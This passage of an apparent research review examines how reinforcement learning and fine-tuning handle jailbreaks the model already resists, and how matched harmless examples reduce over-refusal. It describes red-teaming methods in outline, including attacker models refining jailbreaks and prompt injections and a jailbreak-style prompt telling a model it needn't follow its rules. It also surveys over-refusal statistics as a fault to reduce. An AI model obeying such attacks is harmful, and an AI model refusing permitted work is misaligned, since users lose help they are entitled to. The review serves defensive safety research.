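| 20% | 83% | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 98% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.98 |

Under supervised fine-tuning, an attack that works 2% of the time has 4% as much influence on training as one that works half the time. Under GRPO it has 11% as much, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards (σ) magnifies rare outcomes. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) cites an analysis by Mroueh that found this effect for rare successes, and the arithmetic is the same for rare failures.

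The methods differ most when 98% of the model's responses are harmful. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a refusal it would almost never write itself, while GRPO can't reinforce a refusal until the model samples one.

Gupta and colleagues' counts for Llama-3-8B show that GRPO would get little from a large collection of resisted attacks. By the earlier estimate, eight new rollouts on each of the 2,607 never-failed prompts, nearly 21,000 in all, would produce about 59 harmful answers. At most about 59 of the 2,607 groups, or 2%, would contain a real contrast between harmful and safe answers.

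### Discarding uniform groups

Developers often remove uniform groups to save computing time. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes how dynamic sampling, part of the DAPO method, drops these groups after the rollouts are finished and draws new prompts until the batch is full. This can take a lot of computation. If attacks work 2% of the time, filling a batch with 64 useful groups would take about 430 prompts. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that very hard prompts waste rollouts in the same way as very easy ones.

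Dynamic sampling can also run out of useful groups. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier to label prompts as harmful or safe. The reward was zero if the label was wrong or the output was badly formatted, so in many groups every output scored zero. DAPO kept rejecting these groups and sampling more until it reached its generation limit, which ended training early. The resulting classifier still scored 0.824 on F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms, compared with 0.836 for the classifier trained with GRPO.

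Those groups were uniformly wrong, so they correspond to attacks that always succeed. GRPO got no training signal from them either, but it moved on to the next batch. A developer whose prompts are mostly resisted attacks could hit the same limit, because most groups would be uniformly right. The small difference in F1 is weak evidence about dynamic sampling, because DAPO also changes how the algorithm computes its updates.

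Another approach, GRESO, saves more computing time by predicting from earlier passes which groups will be uniform and skipping them before the model writes anything. Skipping resisted attacks removes an important safeguard, because developers won't see when the model first fails to refuse one. In the earlier example of forgetting, unrelated training cut a refusal rate from 98% to 87%. If the attack were still being sampled, the share of groups containing both refusals and failures would rise from 15% to 67%, and training would start to restore the lost refusals. Developers who rely on reinforcement learning to catch forgotten refusals should therefore keep sampling some of the attacks that the model resists.

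### What still acts on a group of refusals

A uniform group doesn't always leave the model unchanged. Developers often add two terms to the objective, which becomes

reward term − λ₁ *D*(π, π₀) + λ₂ *H*(π).

*D* is the KL divergence between the model in training, π, and a frozen copy of the original, π₀. It keeps the model close to its starting point. *H* is entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more responses. Both terms still apply when every advantage is zero.

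Chen and colleagues work out the result for prompts on which all the reachable responses are unsafe. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀^α, with α = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂).

Because α is below 1, the model spreads its probability more evenly over unsafe responses. In experiments with GRPO, unsafe answers to difficult prompts became more varied but remained common.

The same algebra applies to an attack that the model refuses, though Chen and colleagues don't discuss that case. They gave the KL and entropy terms a weight of 1 each, so α is one half. If refusing and complying were each a single response, a refusal rate of 98% would drift towards 87.5%, at least until harmful answers appeared in the groups and the reward term countered the drift. A smaller entropy weight would reduce the drift. Without the entropy term, the KL term would preserve the refusals,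 much like the distillation that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used for rehearsal.

Resisted attacks can help preserve refusals even when their advantages are zero, if the KL term is strong relative to the entropy term. Dynamic sampling loses this benefit because it discards groups with zero advantages.

### When some refusals score higher than others

Many developers score responses on a scale. Suppose a judge gives seven refusals 0.90 and gives the eighth, which has a slightly clearer explanation, 0.91. Dividing by σ removes the size of the gap, so the eighth refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the eighth response were a refusal and the other seven were harmful answers.

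Developers usually add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but this constant dampens only differences of about its own size. *TRCA* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, sets the advantages to zero when all outcomes are equal, to avoid amplifying numerical noise. That rule wouldn't apply to outcomes of 0.90 and 0.91.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If all eight rollouts are refusals, their effects on the decision to refuse cancel out, and training only changes how the model words its refusals. This could be useful if the judge rewards specific reasons. If it rewards a stock apology, the model will repeat that apology more often. In *Refuse without Refusal*, this made models refuse more harmless prompts.

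A judge's mistake affects training in the same way as a real difference in quality. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as harmful, about 8% of groups from an always-resisted attack will contain a wrongly flagged refusal, which gets an advantage of −2.65. If an attack actually produces harmful answers 0.3% of the time, about three-quarters of the flagged answers would be false alarms, so most of the apparent corrections would teach the model to avoid a good refusal. Razin and colleagues found that ranking refusals against each other in preference training could make models comply, but it is uncertain whether GRPO carries the same risk.

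Graded scores can also teach a model to recognise the user's intent, which matters more than phrasing. Ferrao and colleagues had their classifier state that intent before giving a label. In one version, any correctly labelled and formatted answer got full marks. In another, a judge also compared the stated intent with one that a person had written, so answers in a group could score differently even if all their labels were correct. Average F1 was 0.818 in the first version and 0.836 in the second, with the largest gains on XSTest and ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations. The second version also changed the rewards in groups with some wrong labels, so the gain may not come from the groups in which every label was correct. Still, the result suggests that scores for refusals should reward the model for identifying what is wrong with a request.

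### Supplying refusals that the model rarely writes

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at both extremes. About 800 of their prompts were direct harmful requests that the model already refused. Another 800 or so were disguised versions that had succeeded, written by an attacking model that they had also trained with GRPO. The reward was

0 for complying, or 0.55 + 0.45*Q* for refusing,

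where *Q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the refusal explains itself and offers a safe alternative.

Markasserithodi and colleagues report almost no training signal at either extreme. For the disguised requests, this follows from the formula, since every answer in a group of harmful answers scores zero. For the direct requests, it can only be true of the decision to refuse, because the refusals scored anywhere from 0.55 to 1, and dividing by σ would have turned even small differences between them into full-sized advantages.

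Even so, GRPO raised the refusal rate on the disguised requests from 0% to 48%. The model wrote a group of six rollouts per prompt. If it refused a disguised request 2% of the time, about 11% of groups would contain a refusal, and a lone refusal would get an advantage of +2.24. Each refusal makes the next more likely, so the signal grows as training proceeds. With attacks that the model mostly resists, training weakens the signal because each improvement makes failures rarer.

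To make the new refusals reliable, the researchers added a round of supervised fine-tuning on three equal parts:

- Refusals of disguised requests. These were the best of several that the model wrote at a high temperature, or another model's refusals where it wrote none.
- The model's own refusals of direct requests, generated at temperature zero.
- Helpful answers to ordinary harmless prompts from Alpaca.

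The stated one-to-one ratio of harmful to harmless prompts doesn't fit three equal parts. The refusals of direct requests are included as rehearsal on requests the model already resists, to maintain the quality of those refusals.

StrongREJECT, the main measure, scores each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for convincing and specific harmful help. The average score on five kinds of attack absent from the training data fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after one cycle of attack and defence, and to 0.115 after three. However, the training also made the model much less useful. After the first cycle, the model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but it refused 55.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, including 92% of those set in games or fiction. Its score on MT-Bench fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

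None of their experiments left out the model's own refusals, so the effect of those refusals is unknown. The only ablation changed the source of the disguised requests. The average score fell by 28.6% with attacks from PAIR, an existing method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, and by 43.2% with attacks from their own attacker.

Rehearsing direct English requests didn't protect every refusal. On JailbreakBench requests translated into languages with little training data, the model's refusal rate fell from 92% before training to 77% after the first cycle. But on translated requests from another collection, it rose from 54% to 69%, so the losses were not general.

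Chen and colleagues combined supervised and reinforcement learning in a single step. Their method, Beacon, adds the likelihood of a stored safe response to the GRPO objective for every harmful prompt. The stored responses came from ThinkSafe. Beacon has three other parts:

- It drops the quarter of each group's rollouts with the least contrast.
- It takes usefulness and honesty into account when it scores answers to harmless prompts.
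- It adds a KL penalty on harmless prompts to keep the model close to its original behaviour there.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The failure rate is the same four-test average as in the ThinkSafe study.

| Training | Average failure rate | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 2.0% |
| ThinkSafe, supervised only | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Beacon without stored responses | 4.7% | 1.6% |
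| Beacon | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the stored responses did much better here than GRPO alone, as one would expect if many groups were uniformly unsafe. Removing those responses from Beacon more than doubled its failure rate. But the ablation figures need some caution, because for one partial version Chen and colleagues report an average failure rate of 2.36% and an XSTest refusal rate of 14.4%, which alone would add 3.6 points to a four-test average.

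In Chen and colleagues' comparison, three general remedies for uniform groups did no better than plain GRPO, with failure rates between 16.1% and 16.5%. The comparison doesn't include RL-ZVP, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes as giving uniform groups an advantage based on how uncertain the model was about each token.

Beacon uses stored refusals even for attacks that the model always resists. Chen and colleagues regard a group of responses that are all safe as a sign that little training is left to do, and their reason for adding stored refusals applies to prompts on which the model keeps failing. They didn't try adding refusals only for those prompts, so their results don't show whether adding them for the other prompts helped.

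### Rewarding agents that ignore injected instructions

Developers also use reinforcement learning against prompt injections. In a post about Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes putting injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, on similar training to "reward the model for ignoring malicious instructions". Neither account covers what happens to injections that the model always ignores.

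OpenAI has since published more detail in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes training an attacking model against several defending models at once. A defender earned its reward only if it ignored the injection and also completed the user's task. An injection that the defender always resists can therefore still produce different rewards across attempts, if the defender completes the task in some and fails in others.

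Suppose an agent ignores an injected instruction in all eight rollouts but finishes the user's report in only six. Under GRPO, a reward that also counts finishing the report would give those six rollouts an advantage of +0.58 and the other two −1.73. (OpenAI doesn't name its algorithm, so its numbers may differ.) If the agent abandoned the report because the injected text alarmed it, training would discourage that overreaction. With a reward only for resisting, all eight rollouts would score the same and the model would learn nothing about the abandoned reports.

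For jailbreaks, OpenAI used a rubric that measures how close an answer comes to a maximally harmful one, and trained the defender to minimise that score. Differences between two safe answers can therefore affect training. If one refusal contains slightly more background about the topic than another, the rubric might give it a higher score, and dividing by σ would enlarge the difference.

Most resisted attempts in this system never become training data for the defender. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and uses its responses to revise them before submitting a final attack. OpenAI discards the defender's responses to the drafts, so a failed draft is useful only for writing a better attack.

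*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of search to train GPT-5-Mini to follow a developer's instructions when a less trusted message contradicts them. The attacker was a fixed model, but its attacks became harder during training because it tested each draft on the latest version of the defender. This reduces the share of attacks that the defender always resists, without any filter. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

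The training also included harmless requests that the attacker had rewritten to look forbidden, and it counted refusing them as failure. On held-out tasks of that type, the success rate rose from 79% to 100%, but on a similar outside test it fell from 91% to 90%. OpenAI's own measure of users' preference for the model's style also fell slightly.

Weaker attacks can still be useful for training. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by average success rate against a defending model, then trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the attacks in every held-out group, and 89% in the best one. These groups included the stronger attacks and unfamiliar kinds of task. This is encouraging for developers whose attacks rarely succeed, but OpenAI reports no matching model trained on the stronger half. The weaker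 attacks may also have succeeded fairly often, since GPT-Red had refined them against a defender, so the result is little evidence about attacks that never work.

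## Which training examples stop a model from refusing harmless requests?

Training a model to refuse attacks also makes it refuse some harmless requests, because the model learns to associate refusal with harmless features of the attacks, such as a fictional framing or a phrase like "help me make a video". The best-supported remedy is to add training examples that pair harmless requests containing these features with helpful answers. General harmless examples seem to help much less.

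### More safety data

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples in steps from none to about 100,000. The model's average helpfulness score stayed flat. False refusals rose with the amount of safety data, but even with all of it, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. It wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts that contained alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

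In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) saw a stronger effect with far less data. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals of harmful requests, to 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model much safer. With 2,000, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. The largest safety set in each study made up about a tenth of the training data.

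The Llama 2 team also found that safety training could make good responses worse. As ThinkSafe did later, they trained the model on responses it had written with a safety instruction. This helped a lot when the original response was poor, but when it was good, the new one was often vaguer and full of generic warnings. So they kept a new response only if a reward model scored it higher than the original, which would leave out many attacks the model already handled well.

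Later work indicates that the content of safety data matters more than its quantity, although these results might suggest using less of it. *Refuse without Refusal* combined 1,024 ordinary examples with varying amounts of Bianchi and colleagues' safety data. The table shows how many of XSTest's harmless prompts Llama-3.1-8B answered.

| Safety examples | Stock refusal only | Stock refusal and reason | Reason only |
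|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

Eight times as much safety data barely reduced one model's helpfulness when the responses gave only reasons. The three other models lost some helpfulness (Qwen2.5-7B fell from 65% to 54%), so the amount of safety data still matters.

The same study examined which words of a prompt most influenced the first token of the response. Across 79 harmless XSTest prompts, the model trained on stock refusals with reasons depended mainly on risky-sounding words in 48 and on uninformative words in 24. The model trained on reasons alone depended on words that carried the meaning of the request in 78 of the 79.

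Relying on surface features can also lead a model to comply with attacks. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same content phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide..."). The models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions.

Meta added borderline prompts to the training data for Llama 3, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes them as crucial to keeping false refusals low. Meta also found that 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than 70-billion-parameter models to be comparably safe, and that balancing safety against false refusals was harder for the smaller models. Most experiments on over-refusal use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they may exaggerate the problem for larger ones.

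### Removing the harm from harmful requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested whether models associate refusal with the harmless parts of a request. Xue, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and write a version that kept only those. For example, a request for the steps to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. If GPT-4o refused to answer the new version, the researchers tried again. They call the rewritten requests refusal triggers.

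They then trained Llama-3-Uncensored, a public version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses, on refusals and measured how often it refused the stripped requests. GPT-4o also wrote looser versions, further from the original. In the last column, the loss weighted refusals at 20% and harmless examples at 80%.

| Version of the stripped request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and harmless examples |
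|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The 100% figure is weak evidence that the model learned specific cues, because the model also refused 96% of the loosest versions and may simply have learned to refuse nearly everything. The last column is better evidence, because refusals fell by 26 percentage points as the requests moved away from the training data, while before training the gap between the closest and loosest versions was under two points.

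Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-2-Chat, which had already been through safety training. After the new training, the model refused 67% of the closest versions and 32% of the loosest. Milder wording explains part of that gap, because the model had refused 22% of the closest versions and 3% of the loosest before the new training.

They also compared the model's activations on ordinary user questions with its activations on the stripped requests. The questions the model refused were closer to the stripped requests than the questions it answered were. This fits their explanation, but a correlation can't show that the similarity caused the refusals.

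### Matched examples and general ones

If refusal attaches to these innocent parts, then answering the stripped requests should detach it. Xue and colleagues trained models on the same refusals with either about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca or 248 of the stripped requests with helpful answers. These are the results for Llama-3-Uncensored:

| Test | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
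|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard, harmless prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless prompts refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Koala, ordinary user questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SORRY-Bench, attack success | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Models trained on the matched examples refused far fewer harmless requests, with about one-ninetieth of the data. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the level before training, but every refusal rate in the table is higher after training (last column) than before it (first column). With two other training methods, only two of ten refusal rates fell.

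The general examples also did suspiciously badly. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers refused 96% of school maths problems, yet Bianchi and colleagues saw no loss of general ability with a similar mixture. Training may have drawn refusals and harmless examples in fixed proportions, in which case a single pass through the Alpaca data would have repeated a few hundred refusals dozens of times. Whatever the cause, a model that refuses almost everything is a poor baseline for measuring robustness, so the rise in attack success from 1.4% to 8.0% probably overstates how much the matched examples reduced robustness.

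The comparison under reinforcement learning is more useful, because there the model trained with Alpaca refused no maths problems and only 6.7% of the Koala questions. Matched examples cut refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 98.5% to 57.1%, but the model became substantially less robust, with attack success on SORRY-Bench rising from 8.2% to 25.3%.

Another experiment separates closeness from quantity. Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with the looser versions, which came from the same requests.

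| Harmless training examples | Koala questions refused | SORRY-Bench attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped requests | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| One detail dropped | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Several details dropped | 60.3% | 4.2% |

The loosest versions worked no better than Alpaca, which left refusals at 57.2%. Near-miss learning predicts this result, which is the paper's best evidence that harmless examples help because they are close to the harmful ones.

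All these rates come from keyword matching, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase like "Sorry, I cannot". A nonsensical reply to a harmful request therefore counts as a successful attack, and an evasive reply to a harmless one counts as help. The harmful requests were also mostly plain, so the study provides little evidence about jailbreak frames.

### Harmless requests written like jailbreaks

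*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes harmless requests written like jailbreaks. GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests and plain harmless ones that resemble them. The researchers then rewrote both kinds with two to seven tactics taken from real users' jailbreak attempts, which gave four kinds of example. For each harmful jailbreak, the target response was the refusal of the matching plain request. GPT-3.5 wrote helpful answers to the harmless prompts.

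The researchers trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of this data, with up to 50,000 examples of each kind. The columns show attack success on WildJailbreak's jailbreaks, refusals of its harmless jailbreak-style prompts, and attack success on two outside tests, HarmBench and "Do Anything Now" (a set of jailbreak templates written by people).

| Safety data added | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts refused | HarmBench | "Do Anything Now" |
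|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 59.1% | 66.0% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 43.7% |
| Jailbreaks only | 1.0% | 54.8% | 32.1% | 44.3% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless versions | 2.5% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 16.0% |
| All harmful, no harmless | 0.2% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 36.7% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 14.0% |

When trained on safety data without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. It refused only 7% to 10% of XSTest's plainly worded harmless prompts, close to the 8.4% it refused when trained with no safety data. The over-refusal was therefore largely specific to the jailbreak style, as one would expect if the model had learned to associate that style with refusal.

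Adding the harmless examples nearly eliminated this over-refusal. The success rate of jailbreaks of the same kind rose only from 0.2% to 1.7%, and that of the outside jailbreak templates fell from 36.7% to 14.0%. Harmless examples in the same style may have made the model rely on the content of a request, which would also help when the style is new. The larger amount of training data could also have contributed.

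No run combined all the harmful data with only plain harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether the jailbreak-style harmless prompts were essential. The 1.6% refusal rate may not carry over to what real users write, because it was measured on only 250 harmless prompts, which came from the same process as the training prompts.

Adding more safety data helped when the mixture included both harmful and harmless examples. The researchers averaged the share of harmful requests that failed and the share of harmless requests that the model answered. To get this average above 95%, they needed up to 60,000 safety examples alongside 150,000 general ones, a much larger share than in the 2023 studies. Gupta and colleagues had less success mixing in look-alikes from the same source, possibly because they used only about 1,200 and started from models that already refused many harmless prompts.

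### Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse

Another approach is to search for harmless prompts that existing models refuse, which amounts to mining hard negatives. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built about 16,000 such prompts in 44 sensitive categories with a loop of language models:

1. One model extracts the people, places, objects and ideas from a toxic prompt.
2. A generator uses them to write a prompt that looks unsafe but is harmless.
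3. A discriminator judges whether the prompt is really unsafe, and the generator uses its feedback in the next attempt.
4. Four other models try to answer, and the prompt survives only if at least one refuses.
5. A final model checks that the surviving prompt is harmless.

The target answers first distinguish a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one. They then answer the safe reading in detail and explain what would be risky about the unsafe one. People checked the roughly 1,100 prompts in the test set.

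Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 FalseReject examples. They did this for both ordinary and reasoning models. The table shows the share of prompts that Llama-3-8B handled acceptably, by their definition.

| Training | AdvBench (harmful) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject test (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, general data | 100% | 44.6% | 57.4% |
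| Ordinary model, with FalseReject | 100% | 64.7% | 98.8% |
| Reasoning model, general data | 17.1% | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Reasoning model, with FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary model stopped refusing many harmless prompts and stayed safe. The reasoning model had the opposite problem of answering nearly everything. It became safe after training on prompts that were all supposed to be harmless. A plausible explanation is that the training answers state what would be unsafe, so the model can learn to tell safe requests from unsafe ones even though none of the answers is a plain refusal.

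The near-perfect scores need some caution because the study counts a partial answer that avoids harmful content as a success for both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave every request a cautious, partly helpful reply would score 100% on both, and the training answers are much like that. The smaller gain on OR-Bench-Hard is probably a better guide than the gain on FalseReject's own test, although some of the entities in the toxic prompts also came from OR-Bench.

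Training on FalseReject didn't weaken the models against jailbreaks. In all eleven comparisons, across three models and four kinds of attack, attacks succeeded slightly to moderately less often with it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of one attack that searches for adversarial strings fell from 51.5% to 45.5%. But some of the other attacks succeeded around 80% to 90% of the time either way, so in those cases the models had little robustness to lose.

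### Over-refusal in frontier models

Large developers now report that their models refuse very few harmless requests in many of their tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of harmless requests with rich context. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company described in April 2026, refused 0.04% of harmless requests about child safety, compared with 0.67% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview refused 0.01% of harmless requests about disordered eating.

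Such figures depend heavily on the prompts, as they did for Llama 2. In its July 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests), Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's over-refusal as among the lowest of any recent model. But Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the difficult harmless prompts mentioned at the start, not counting those a filter blocked.

A newer model can be much better at refusing malicious requests but also refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic found this when it compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 on coding tasks related to cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects, using challenging requests from real users and human attackers.

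Filters cause some of the remaining over-refusal. Anthropic says the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless uses out of caution. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the tester Artificial Analysis ran its index on the earlier Fable 5, the system fell back to another model on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Training the main model on better examples can't fix that, but training the classifiers on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones could help. We can't tell from any of these figures which training examples produced the low rates.

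### Making a benign twin from a resisted attack

A developer can turn a resisted attack into a matched example, or benign twin, by replacing the harmful aim with a harmless one and keeping the frame, topic, length and tone, as in the earlier pair of crime-novel scenes about email. A person should check that the twin is harmless and that nothing else important has changed.

The twin is useful before any training, because it can reveal why the model refused. The developer samples several responses to the attack, to its twin and to plain versions of both. Here are invented refusal rates for two models:

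| Request | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, heroine breaks into a neighbour's email | 98% | 98% |
| Novel, heroine finds someone reading her email | 3% | 90% |
| Plain request to break into a neighbour's email | 97% | 60% |
| Plain question about spotting an intruder in one's own email | 1% | 2% |

Both models resist the attack equally often, but Model A refuses because of the harmful aim, while Model B refuses mostly because of the novel. Training Model B on its correct refusal would reinforce the wrong cue, and testing on the attack alone would not reveal the problem. Each pair can be scored by multiplying the chance that the model refuses the attack by the chance that it answers the harmless twin. Model A scores about 95% and Model B about 10%. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero.

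If the model answers the twin reliably, the pair needs no correction and can go into a regression test. If it refuses the twin, the refusal is worth correcting, but the developer needs a good answer to train on. Gupta and colleagues had to drop harmless prompts that their model always refused because they had no answer for it to imitate. Developers might solve this by reversing ThinkSafe's method, telling the model that the request is harmless and training on the answers it then gives. Nobody in the studies described so far has tried this.

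Twins can introduce cues of their own. In the filing-cabinet example, GPT-4o made the request harmless partly by adding the words "legally and securely". If many twins contain such words, the model may learn to answer whenever it sees them, and an attacker can easily add them to a harmful request. The developer can test for this by adding the same words to known attacks and checking whether more of the attacks succeed.

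Some frames are also hard to make harmless. One of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts asks about prejudice against left-handed people, but first tells the model that it needn't follow its existing rules. The topic is innocent, but a developer might not want the model to learn to accept that kind of instruction. Before writing the target response, the developer has to decide whether the model should answer such a prompt and, if so, whether it should ignore the instruction.

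### What pairing costs in robustness

The earlier burglary example shows why harmless twins can make a model weaker against one attack and stronger against another. In that small model, role-play, locks and intent to steal each had a weight that started at zero. Suppose two training runs take the same number of small steps on the attack, but the second run also takes a step on the harmless twin each time.

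| Request | Refused after training on the attack alone | Refused after training on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The attack, with all three features | 99% | 94% |
| The twin, with role-play and locks | 96% | 7% |
| Plain request to steal something else | 82% | Over 99% |

Training on the harmless twin lowers the weights on role-play and locks, which had helped the model refuse the attack, so the attack succeeds about six times as often. The weight on intent grows to compensate, and the model becomes much better at refusing a theft request that involves neither role-play nor locks. Training on the pair for about six times as many steps would bring refusals of the attack back to 99%.

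In WildJailbreak's results too, familiar jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often and unfamiliar ones much less often. The loss of robustness was far larger in Xue and colleagues' reinforcement learning run, and that study didn't test whether robustness to unfamiliar jailbreak styles improved in return. A developer who adds twins should therefore measure attack success on frames absent from the training data, as well as on the attacks the twins came from.

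The attacks also need to stay in the training data alongside their harmless twins. A model trained only on harmless crime-novel scenes may learn to answer every request for such a scene, including the attack it used to refuse. A resisted attack is therefore worth including even if the model rarely fails on it, because training on the twin alone could weaken that refusal. The studies of matched examples took their harmful requests from general collections without checking whether the model already refused them, so they don't show whether twins of resisted attacks work as well as twins of successful ones.
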